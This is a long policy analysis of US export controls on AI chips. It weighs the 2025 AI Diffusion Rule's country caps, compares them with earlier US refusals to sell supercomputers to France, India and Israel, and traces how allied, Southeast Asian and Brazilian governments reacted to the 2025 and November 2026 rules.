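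The second argument for the caps was that they would keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. Companies would have had to find suitable sites there, and CSIS thought many could. The United States and the 18 exempt places already had more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity, and Australia was well placed to take projects displaced from Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment added that the rule made sense only if the United States also reformed its permitting and energy policies so that developers could build at home.

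Even if the clusters stayed in allied countries, other developers might have managed with less computing power. ITIF cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a highly capable model at a fraction of its rivals' costs. CSIS expected limits to encourage efficient models that anyone could download and adapt. A country without a large cluster could then use and improve advanced AI, though it would struggle to train the largest models.

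Supporters also saw the caps as a way to persuade partners to adopt American security standards. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials found no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips, so partners would have had little choice. Under the pressure CSIS describes, the owner of a new data center with loans to repay could not afford to leave it empty while waiting for approval, and would lease it to an American cloud company that already had permission. Local customers would then build their software around that company's services, making it expensive to switch providers.

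This leverage lasts only while substitutes are poor. CSIS expected it to last as long as complying cost less than switching, other chips remained too inefficient even for less demanding work, and China advanced more slowly than Washington anticipated. ITIF thought China was already catching up, and cited forecasts that a new Huawei chip would match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of its cost. But a competitive chip helps partners only if Huawei can make enough to export. CSIS cited a projection of 1.8 million Huawei chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI processors in the United States.

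Critics warned that the limits would reduce demand for American chips. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that foreign sales pay for the next generation of chips, so lower sales would eventually weaken American companies. This assumes that chips refused to one buyer would go unsold. While chips are scarce, another buyer will take them, often an American cloud company that can rent them to the customers who were refused. The lost sales would become serious if production caught up with demand.

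Brookings also objected to the 25 and 7 percent limits on cloud companies' computing power in second-tier countries, because a company could use up most of its allowance in three large markets, such as India and Brazil, and leave little for smaller countries. This objection is stronger, because the smaller countries would have had few other ways to obtain chips beyond their caps.

The critics also warned that partners would turn to other suppliers. Brookings named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries able to invest in supply chains outside US jurisdiction, and expected closer technological ties with China. But to escape the foreign direct product rule, an Indian company would need its own chip design, as well as a factory and machines free of the American technology the rule covers.

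CSIS thought a more limited form of independence was possible. Several second-tier countries might cooperate on chips for particular industrial uses, or build on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design, without trying to match Nvidia's best products. CSIS cautioned that most AI chips of this kind were at an early stage. Like the backup in the example, they would be inferior to American chips but useful if access became uncertain.

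Supporters had the better argument about the first few years, when partners could find few substitutes. The critics' argument depends on what partners and Chinese manufacturers could build over a longer period, and whether the threat of limits would make them build it sooner.

### Four predictions

1. Partners that expect good relations with the United States will make concessions, often before limits take effect. Where governments publicly take up their companies' cause, the United States will be more likely to soften its demands. Widespread refusal by close allies, without any American retreat, would count against this prediction.

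2. Announced limits will lead partners to invest in their own computing capacity, and some of this investment will continue after the limits are withdrawn. Projects that governments had already funded before January 2025 are not evidence of this effect.

3. Most partners will seek a partial alternative and keep using American chips for their most demanding work. Purchases from China will grow only as fast as Chinese companies can supply chips for export. A rapid move to Huawei by countries that can still buy from Nvidia would contradict this.

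4. Joint research will suffer most in projects that need large clusters and cannot rent them elsewhere. If collaboration falls equally in fields that use little computing power, visa rules or political tensions are a more likely cause than chip limits.

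## Earlier cases: France, India and Israel refused powerful computers

The United States began withholding powerful computers from friendly countries in the 1960s, out of concern about nuclear weapons. France, India and Israel each waited years for American machines, and France and India launched national computing programs in the meantime. Because these disputes ended long ago, researchers can check theoretical predictions about partner countries against the outcomes.

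### The machines France could not buy

France was a NATO ally, but it wanted nuclear weapons under its own command. In April 1964, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred US agencies from helping. The ban covered equipment sales likely to significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French weapons program, or to mark the United States as a major supplier. Agencies were to continue other cooperation.

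That year the American company Control Data announced the 6000 series, which included the 6600, the fastest computer of its time. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran both civil and military nuclear research, was interested. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk answered a November 1964 query about two computer sales and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He urged approving the uranium request because the United States had promised the uranium in a 1959 agreement and refusal would look like a broken commitment. No such agreement covered the computers, and he made no recommendation on them.

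Washington then refused a license, though historians disagree about the date. Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, gives May 1965. Beltran and Griset (2006), in *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique*, date the refusal of a Control Data 6600 to May 1966 and write that it worsened relations already strained by President de Gaulle's wish to leave NATO's integrated command.

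The two governments compromised in October 1966. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the civil side of the CEA received a 6600 a year later and an IBM 360/91 in 1968, while the ban remained for the weapons division. A policy aimed at the weapons researchers had thus delayed their civil colleagues.

The ban probably did little to delay the French hydrogen bomb. France tested one in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test, whereas China needed less than three. The physicist Pierre Billaud, who until 1966 directed the laboratory that designed the weapons, blames the delay on weak political support and the lack of a workable design. His team already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch. A colleague found the key to the design in April 1967, six months before the 6600 reached the civil side. Billaud had a reputation to defend because he lost his post during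 the search, but the sequence of events supports his account.

Washington loosened the restrictions in stages. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971) announced that France would have to give special assurances only for computers that could move more than 200 million bits per second internally. A few years later, the weapons division ordered a newer Control Data machine, the 7600, after Kissinger hinted that the United States might allow it. IBM protested because officials had advised it in 1974 not to pursue a similar sale.

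Some officials wanted France to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty or restrict its nuclear exports in return. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that a single computer gave the United States enough leverage to secure either. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, written in 1976, Kissinger nevertheless hoped that approval would make France more cooperative on nuclear exports. He argued that refusal would offend the French and might slow their weapons program somewhat, but would not stop it. The archived copy of his memorandum records no decision by Ford.

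### Bull and the Plan Calcul

In July 1966, the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a program to build a national computer industry. The plan had a commercial cause as well as the American refusal, which popular accounts often present as the reason for it. Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, had been running out of money. Time's *France Gored Bull* describes how the government blocked General Electric's offer of a reported $40 million for 20 percent of the shares and promised "a purely French solution". The government found none, and General Electric took control of Bull in 1964.

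That takeover came before the refusal, whichever date is right. If Washington refused the 6600 only in May 1966, much of the planning also came before the refusal. French officials had written a report on the computer industry in December 1965 and were discussing a computing research institute by February 1966, so the refusal would have added urgency to an existing plan. If the earlier date is right, the refusal could more easily have been a cause of the plan.

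The plan did not produce a substitute for the machine France had been refused. According to Mounier-Kuhn, it aimed at mid-range business computers, and its proposal for a very large one remained vague. The new national manufacturer, Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), began by making an American design under license. Its later Iris 80 was roughly equivalent to a model in IBM's 360 range, which dated from 1964. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the program's archives, concludes that the state had hoped to avoid running the industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

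Meanwhile, France kept buying American computers. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States, and Control Data alone had 32 machines there. In 1975 the government agreed to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company whose sale had caused the alarm. The research institute, IRIA, opened in January 1967 with little money and few industrial partners, but it still exists as Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

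### India's two Crays

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones needed more than 150 hours, by which time over six of the ten days would have passed. But the same machine could also help design nuclear weapons. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier.

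After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that Washington was widely believed to have dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. India had also shown interest in a Japanese machine, but the United States and Japan had agreed in November on rules for competing over the sale, so the Japanese supplier was not entirely independent of Washington.

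India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the deal ended an embarrassing stalemate days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. American arms sales to Pakistan had also damaged relations.

Both sides had compromised, though India may have conceded more. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine remained under direct US security until 1994. In 1992, Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" after aeronautical engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles had been unable to use the machine. Cray saw the episode as proof that the safeguards worked.

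In a second failed sale, Cray built a $10 million machine around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US agencies argued for two years over how to keep weapons designers away from it. India gave up in December 1992, although Washington had never formally refused the sale. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes the computer sitting on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray was using its insides to test spare parts. No one else wanted it because its technology was 11 years old.

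### C-DAC and the PARAM

The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 to build its own supercomputer. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* attributes the decision to a denied sale, but the US government had denied only the machine India first requested, and had approved the smaller Cray ten months before C-DAC's founding. A document published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organization, dates the decision to 1987 and attributes it to the delays over the Cray and a belief that India could develop the technology itself.

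C-DAC's first three-year budget was about $12 million, less than the price of the X-MP/14. C-DAC could not match the speed of Cray's processors, so it linked many ordinary ones and divided the work among them. It delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy for Bangalore, though far less powerful than the best Crays. A PARAM cost about $350,000. Auerbach counted 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. Martin and Raghuram counted 30 sales by 1996, only four of them abroad, which is hard to reconcile with Auerbach's list.

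The comparison of power overstates the PARAM's capability, because a program written for one fast processor may run poorly when divided among many. When engineers moved the weather center's forecasting program from the Cray to three Indian machines, the PARAM gave inexact results and its performance was unstable, according to one of the engineers, who had since left C-DAC to work for Cray's owner. C-DAC's director replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met the required benchmarks.

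Americans drew opposite conclusions from the PARAM. Cray's Lisa Kjaer said that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had worked because it had forced India to build its own machine, which he compared to a pistol next to Cray's assault rifle. These claims can both be true, because India's machines were inferior, but India could use them in its nuclear program without anyone's permission and sell them to countries that Washington distrusted.

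When the United States relaxed its controls, Indian buyers returned. By 1996 even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computers, planned to buy a Cray for high-speed work. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, warned that Indian institutes would then neglect their own machines and that Washington might again refuse to sell to them. India's weather agencies later bought two large Cray systems, one with a speed of 2.8 petaflops, as TOP500's *India installs multi petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers* reported. Meanwhile, C-DAC continued to build PARAMs.

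### Israel's universities and the country tiers of 1996

Israeli universities, including the Technion in Haifa, sought American supercomputers in the late 1980s. Like India, Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and US officials feared that scientists would use the machines to design warheads and missiles. The US government held up the export licenses until the Clinton administration relaxed its position in the 1990s.

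The delay affected whole universities, including researchers in fields like chemistry and climate science whose work had no connection to weapons. Without a supercomputer, they would have had to simplify their models, wait for slower machines or ask colleagues abroad for computing time. Israel did not launch a national program comparable to the Plan Calcul or C-DAC, and its universities kept using American computers.

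In January 1996, the Clinton administration replaced much of this case-by-case bargaining with a system that sorted countries into four groups. The administration measured computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled.

| Group | Some of its members | License required above |
|---|---|---|
| First | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
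| Second | Poland, South Korea, Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia | 10,000 MTOPS |
| Third | India, Israel, China, Russia | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Fourth | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Sales largely banned |

An Israeli university could now buy a fairly powerful computer without a license, although Israel was in the same group as China and Russia. Even for computers below the limits, it still mattered who the buyer was. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes applications to sell two machines, rated at 1,630 and 1,870 MTOPS, to a Russian weapons laboratory. The manufacturer withdrew the applications in May 1996.

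Those two machines cost $1.5 million and $2.6 million. By 2000, the processor in a good desktop computer could reach about 2,000 MTOPS. If the limits had not changed, American companies would soon have needed licenses to export ordinary office equipment, which they sold by the million and foreign rivals could supply too. Buyers could also link small computers into a large one, as C-DAC had done. The government therefore kept raising the limits, and by 2002 the limit for the third group was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

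The 1996 limits applied to each computer, so a country could buy any number of machines below them. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have capped the total computing power a country could buy, so linking smaller machines would not have got around it.

### From supercomputers to AI chips

In India, the dispute over the Cray clearly helped start a national program, and C-DAC outlived the restrictions. India and France both kept buying American machines for demanding work, which fits the prediction that partners will seek a partial alternative rather than break with the dominant supplier. But three cases are too few to show how often refusal has this effect, especially since countries that built an alternative attract more attention than those that waited.

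It is also unclear what would have happened without the refusals. Britain had access to large American computers, yet its government backed a national manufacturer, International Computers Limited, formed by a merger in 1968. France might well have done the same after losing Bull, even without the refusals. In India, the aerospace laboratories and the Bhabha center had started their own computer projects by about 1986, before C-DAC existed, though the dispute over the Cray was already under way.

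India's success would be hard to repeat with AI chips. The PARAM 8000 used processors that India could buy freely from the British company Inmos, and it gained its advantage by linking many of them when Cray still relied on a few fast ones. AI developers already link thousands of chips, so a newcomer cannot catch up merely by doing the same. The foreign direct product rule also now makes it harder to buy processors from another country.

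The earlier restrictions also targeted governments suspected of developing weapons themselves. Washington could separate civil from military users, as it did in France, or supervise a single machine, as it did in India. Today its main concern is diversion, and guards at one computer center cannot stop Chinese customers from renting the same chips as local universities.

The comparison with AI chips holds better for the harm caused by delay. The Cray meant for Bangalore became unsellable while officials discussed safeguards, and newer AI chips also quickly outperform older ones. A buyer who waits two years for a license today could still be far behind when the chips arrive.

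## How governments reacted to the country limits of 2025

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, so countries in the rule's second tier had four months to seek changes. Their governments objected mainly to ranking below other friends of the United States, and few expected to run short of chips soon. Most took the complaint to the new Trump administration, which dropped the rule two days before the deadline.

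### A line through the single market

The rule exempted ten members of the European Union and capped the other 17. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the capped members were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined since 2004, including Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states.

Goods move freely within the EU's single market, but US export law treats each member as a separate country. A company that moved chips from Berlin to Warsaw would have been reexporting them and could have needed a license under the 2025 limits. Investors would also have had a reason to prefer Berlin to Warsaw.

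The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day of the announcement through its vice-president for technology and its trade commissioner. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the United States would benefit if the whole EU could buy chips without limits, and called the EU an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The two officials did not threaten retaliation and said they looked forward to working with the next US administration.

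Members of the European Parliament wrote in a formal question to the Commission that the country tiers challenged the functioning of the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. Parliament debated it on February 11 under a procedure that does not end in a resolution, so the objection came only from the members who asked the question.

On February 19, MEPs on the trade committee asked why the US had treated EU countries differently. A Commission representative answered that the Commission had asked the US for its reasons and received none, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*. The Commission was trying to negotiate, but talks were on hold until the new US administration settled its AI policy.

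### Poland and the Baltic states

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not exempt from the limits, although all four belong to NATO and border Russia. Poland ranked first among allied buyers of American arms in fiscal year 2022–2023, according to Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). Military alliance was therefore not enough to secure an exemption. BIS had published general criteria for the exempt group but did not explain publicly why any particular country had failed to meet them.

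Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, called the decision "incomprehensible" on January 15. The news agency PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reported his complaint that Washington had given Poland no warning and did not understand "that it has a loyal ally". He wanted the United States to treat all EU countries alike, and asked both the Polish foreign minister and Virkkunen to take up the matter. The same day, Jakub Wiśniewski, a deputy foreign minister, met the US ambassador. According to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025), the American side promised further consultations at the technical and political levels.

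President Andrzej Duda said Poland had ended up in the "second basket", outside the group of countries the United States trusted most. Jarosław Królewski, the founder of a Polish AI company, suggested the classification might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

Four days after the announcement, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in Warsaw, published *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*. In it, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) counted about 5,000 advanced chips in Poland, mostly at universities and research centers. That was a tenth of the 50,000 the country could have imported through 2027. They expected minor effects at first, but thought that 50,000 chips would eventually be too few for Polish companies to build leading models, so Poland might have to import such models.

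Wójtowicz and Zaręba recommended that the capped EU members jointly seek a place in the exempt group. Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025 and could use that position to argue for the change. They also advised working with American companies that opposed the rule, above all Nvidia.

Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister of digital affairs, agreed that in its first two years the cap would not halt Polish AI. He saw uncertainty as a more immediate problem. The limits ran to 2027, but a new US administration might rearrange the tiers completely, which made public purchases hard to plan.

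The Baltic governments also invoked NATO. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, complained that Poland and the Baltic states, which he counted among NATO's biggest contributors, were "all on list number 2" (The Baltic Times, *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'*, 2025). His foreign minister called the decision an error that Washington should correct. Kua's *China to probe US chips over dumping, subsidies; Estonia, Lithuania spitting chips* (2025) quotes Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, as saying that "the European Union should be indivisible". The three countries' foreign ministers were more restrained in their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs). They warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and harm to their national AI industries, and offered to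 work with Brussels and Washington on a solution.

In Lithuania, chip importers told Deveikis (2025), a journalist at the public broadcaster LRT, that the controls would not affect them.

With no official explanation, Lithuanian experts suspected that Washington was worried about goods being reexported through the Baltic states to Russia and Central Asia, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025). They also thought the Baltic market might have been too small to matter. The first reason is plausible because BIS said it had considered countries' measures against diversion, but governments cannot fix weaknesses they haven't been told about. Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to state any security concerns publicly and set standards that Poland and the Baltic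 states could meet to join the exempt group.

### Lobbying and requests for exemption

Switzerland questioned the limits publicly and also paid for lobbying. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, which handles Swiss trade policy, had already begun talks with US authorities. It pointed out that American companies such as Google ran research centers in Switzerland and needed the chips there.

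In April the secretariat confirmed that it had hired the law firm Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, to help it obtain full access. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* explains that the contract became known only because US law requires lobbyists to report such work. Other governments may have lobbied without leaving a public record.

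Switzerland had more reason than Poland to worry about supply. The nonprofit CH++ calculated that the cap equaled about 16,500 of the newest chips, and that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60 percent of them.

Portugal's government said almost nothing in public, and two ministries gave no comment to journalists. A source told ECO News that the government had sent its counter-arguments to Washington (*US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases*). ECO News attributed Portugal's exclusion to its close ties to China, whose state holds large stakes in Portuguese companies, including the electricity firms EDP and REN. Yet Portugal had in effect banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2023, going further than most EU members.

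No buyer in Portugal came near the cap. Rui Oliveira, who directs a Portuguese supercomputing center, said that buying even 1,000 H100s would have been national news. He worried instead about the country's image, because a map that separated Portugal from its western European neighbors would make people ask what was wrong with the country.

In early February, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, to exempt Israel from the limits. Lutnick made no promises, and a senior administration official said "we can't start making exceptions right now", according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Netanyahu nevertheless told Israelis that the Americans planned to lift the restrictions.

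India treated the cap as one issue within its broader relationship with the United States. According to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?*, an unnamed official said the cap was "not an immediate crisis." The official said India would raise it through an existing technology partnership, led on the Indian side by the national security adviser. On February 13, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a plan to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure in India using American technology. The caps would have worked against that plan, so India could cite Trump's own commitment in arguing against them.

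Indian and U.S. officials discussed the rule with companies and experts at a meeting in April. According to *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), participants generally agreed that Washington should revise the rule, though they considered its aim of stopping chip trafficking sound. They recommended setting caps according to a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States. Accounting for population would have made a large difference to India, where the default cap allowed about one H100 for every 29,000 people, compared with one for every 14 in Luxembourg.

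Poland also sought a better classification. Gawkowski discussed the restrictions with Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February. A month later, Standerski told Reuters that talks with the new administration were "very constructive" and that Poland had a big chance of joining the exempt group.

### Concessions, early purchases and self-reliance

Some governments offered the United States concessions. By May, Israel was negotiating over stricter controls on its own exports and was willing to compromise quickly. American officials wanted it to control more of what its technology companies sold and to supervise Chinese investment more closely, according to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*. Israel hoped for a wider technology and security partnership in exchange. The United States had been asking since 2021 for rules to stop technology leaking to China,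 and the chip limits added pressure to agree.

EU members also moved closer to the American position. In May they agreed to tighten their own export controls on AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) linked this step to the planned US restrictions on Nvidia processors and to trust between the transatlantic partners. But the EU also wanted to keep such technology from the Russian military and had been working with the United States and other partners on these controls since 2022, so the chip limits were at most one cause.

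Both cases fit the prediction that partners will make concessions before limits take effect. The Israeli case is the clearer evidence because officials were explicitly bargaining over chips.

Colonel Elad Dvir, who headed the AI branch of Israel's defense ministry, told a parliamentary committee that the ministry was speeding up chip purchases before the rule could require it to explain how it would use them, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. Import figures for early 2025 could therefore show a rise caused by the rule, followed by a fall unrelated to refused licenses.

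Calls for self-reliance were less common. In February, Poland's digital ministry announced a project to develop the country's semiconductor industry and strengthen its "technological sovereignty", according to Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). The project aimed to attract foreign investors, so it was not a break with foreign suppliers.

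In India, the end of the rule weakened the case for self-reliance. The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argued that Indian companies could again buy all the chips they needed, so the government should reconsider its emphasis on publicly procured computing power. This argument assumes that the United States would not impose new limits, and a government that doubted this could reasonably keep that emphasis.

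### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and undermined relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

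The diplomatic reason matched what Polish and Baltic ministers had been saying since January. But a week earlier, when the Commerce Department first confirmed its plans, it called the rule too complex and bureaucratic and bad for American innovation, and did not mention allies in the statement Globes quotes. Partners' complaints may have influenced the decision, or they may only have given officials another argument for it.

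The change of president mattered because the new administration had no stake in defending its predecessor's policy. Even so, Trump left the rule in place when he took office, and in February his officials were still refusing exceptions on national security grounds.

Industry lobbying fits the outcome better than the European protests do. The administration could have satisfied Poland and the Baltic states by adding them to the exempt group. Microsoft had also asked mainly for relief for more allies, while Nvidia attacked the whole rule as overreach. The administration instead abandoned the caps for every country, including many that had not protested and that few people would have called close allies.

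Trade strategy offered another motive for dropping the caps. Calcalist's *Trump considers AI chip policy shift that could loosen limits on Israel* cites an April Reuters report that officials were considering scrapping the tiers, which could make chips a more powerful bargaining tool in trade negotiations. If so, the United States dropped the caps more to bargain with each partner separately than to make a concession to them.

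Some partners probably influenced the reversal. Globes attributes it to pressure from Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both Gulf states planned large data centers and had money to invest in the United States, and Trump visited the region in the week of the announcement. Israel's prime minister had made his request in person, but Israeli sources complained that their country was a low priority for Washington.

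Polish politicians competed for credit for the US decision to lift the restrictions. Gawkowski pointed to months of work by the government, and Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had taken Poland's arguments into account. Karol Nawrocki, an opposition-backed candidate in that month's presidential election, said he had urged the change at the White House, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2025). Polish Radio's Washington correspondent rejected this claim because Reuters had reported the plans before Nawrocki's visit, according to Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025). The timing does not rule out the government's claim, since its talks had begun in January. BIS did not credit any partner government in its announcement.

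Nvidia's campaign and the administration's trade plans thus explain the decision better than European protests, which at most reinforced it.

### Signs of lasting damage

Poland's government had more reason to stress its offence at the limits while it was seeking a concession than after it succeeded. In February, Standerski told a parliamentary committee that the limits could harm economic relations with the United States. In May, Sikorski called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said Poland's quota had been "five times more than we need", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. He said the government had been annoyed about the "categories and groups". Poland's embassy thanked the Trump administration and said it looked forward to a deeper partnership.

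In March, Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła argued in Small Wars Journal that the rushed announcement had created doubt about the alliance. But they relied on what Polish politicians and commentators had said, and expected Poland to keep buying American weapons and hosting American troops.

Investment decisions are better evidence because they cost money. Merlin Properties, a Spanish developer, was building a data center near Lisbon with the American company Edged Energy. In spring 2025, Merlin cut the planned capacity to a third. Its chief executive told shareholders that it had removed 72 megawatts from Portugal and added 78 in Madrid, according to ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025). The Portugal News (2025) reported that the company gave US policy as the reason. The limits exempted Spain but not Portugal, so they moved investment from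 one EU country to another even though they never took effect.

The loss seems to have been temporary. By May 2026, Merlin and Edged planned up to 1,300 megawatts of data center capacity in the Lisbon region, 18 times what Merlin had moved to Madrid, according to The Portugal News (2026). Most of this had not been built, since Lisbon's working data centers had a total capacity of 25 megawatts.

The EU later pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, but the pledge is weak evidence of trust because it was part of a trade deal made under the threat of tariffs. The tariffs also make it hard to tell whether the chip caps caused any later strain. By April 2025, the Swiss officials lobbying for chips in Washington were also trying to avert a 31 percent tariff on their country's exports.

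## How Southeast Asia and Brazil reacted to the rule of November 2026

BIS announced its new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The European governments that protested in 2025 had four months to seek changes and a new administration to appeal to. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil had neither, and most of their governments either promised to cooperate or said they were studying the rule. Malaysia was the most explicit in public about what it would not accept.

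### Why Washington named these countries

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data center investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone, 44 percent of all investment approved in those six months. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) gives these figures and an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The main hub is Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its governments' professed neutrality and eagerness to do business with both Washington and Beijing.

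Malaysian authorities knew little about who used the chips. Importers needed no license, and data centers did not have to disclose their customers. Nvidia required its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. A partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the 758 that the new rule allows without a license.

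An investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, also increased the pressure on the Commerce Department. US and Singaporean authorities were examining whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. The rule therefore probably reflects political pressure as well as a judgment about the five countries.

According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), BIS did not explain in the rule why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs, and the most likely reason is a data center under construction at the port of Pecém for the Chinese-owned company TikTok. If so, a single project has led to a license requirement for Brazilian buyers with no connection to China.

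### Earlier enforcement

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. It brought the charges under its own law, not US export controls. Singapore also began investigating several companies that year, including Megaspeed. On November 12, 2026, its authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in that investigation.

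In July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. But without complete import records, customs officers cannot easily tell which chips should still be in Malaysia. The permits also don't stop Chinese companies from using chips in Malaysia remotely, since those chips never leave the country.

Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks without chips, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

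On May 31, 2026, the U.S. government had tried to close a different gap by issuing guidance that Chinese-owned companies outside China needed licenses too. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through that gap in the year after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter.

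The guidance had limited consequences for host countries. Data centers could keep using and servicing the chips they had, and they could still rent them to Chinese companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance was also weak because chip factories no longer had to check as carefully whether they were producing for Chinese shell companies. The November rule covers both chip rentals and chip factories.

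Malaysia and Singapore had therefore taken some of the steps Washington wanted, but these did not keep them off the list.

### Singapore's offer of cooperation

By the next morning, Singapore's ministries for digital development and trade had issued a joint statement calling the country a trusted international business hub with a strong rule of law. They said they did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to violate other countries' export controls. They were also discussing with American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. This request was narrower than Poland's in 2025, which was for a better classification for the whole country.

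Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said at a conference in San Francisco that week that Singapore and the United States had quickly agreed to stay in contact about investigations involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported on November 18 that they would also follow up on ways to preserve access to American technology. The two governments agreed only to keep talking, and no one was exempted from the license requirement.

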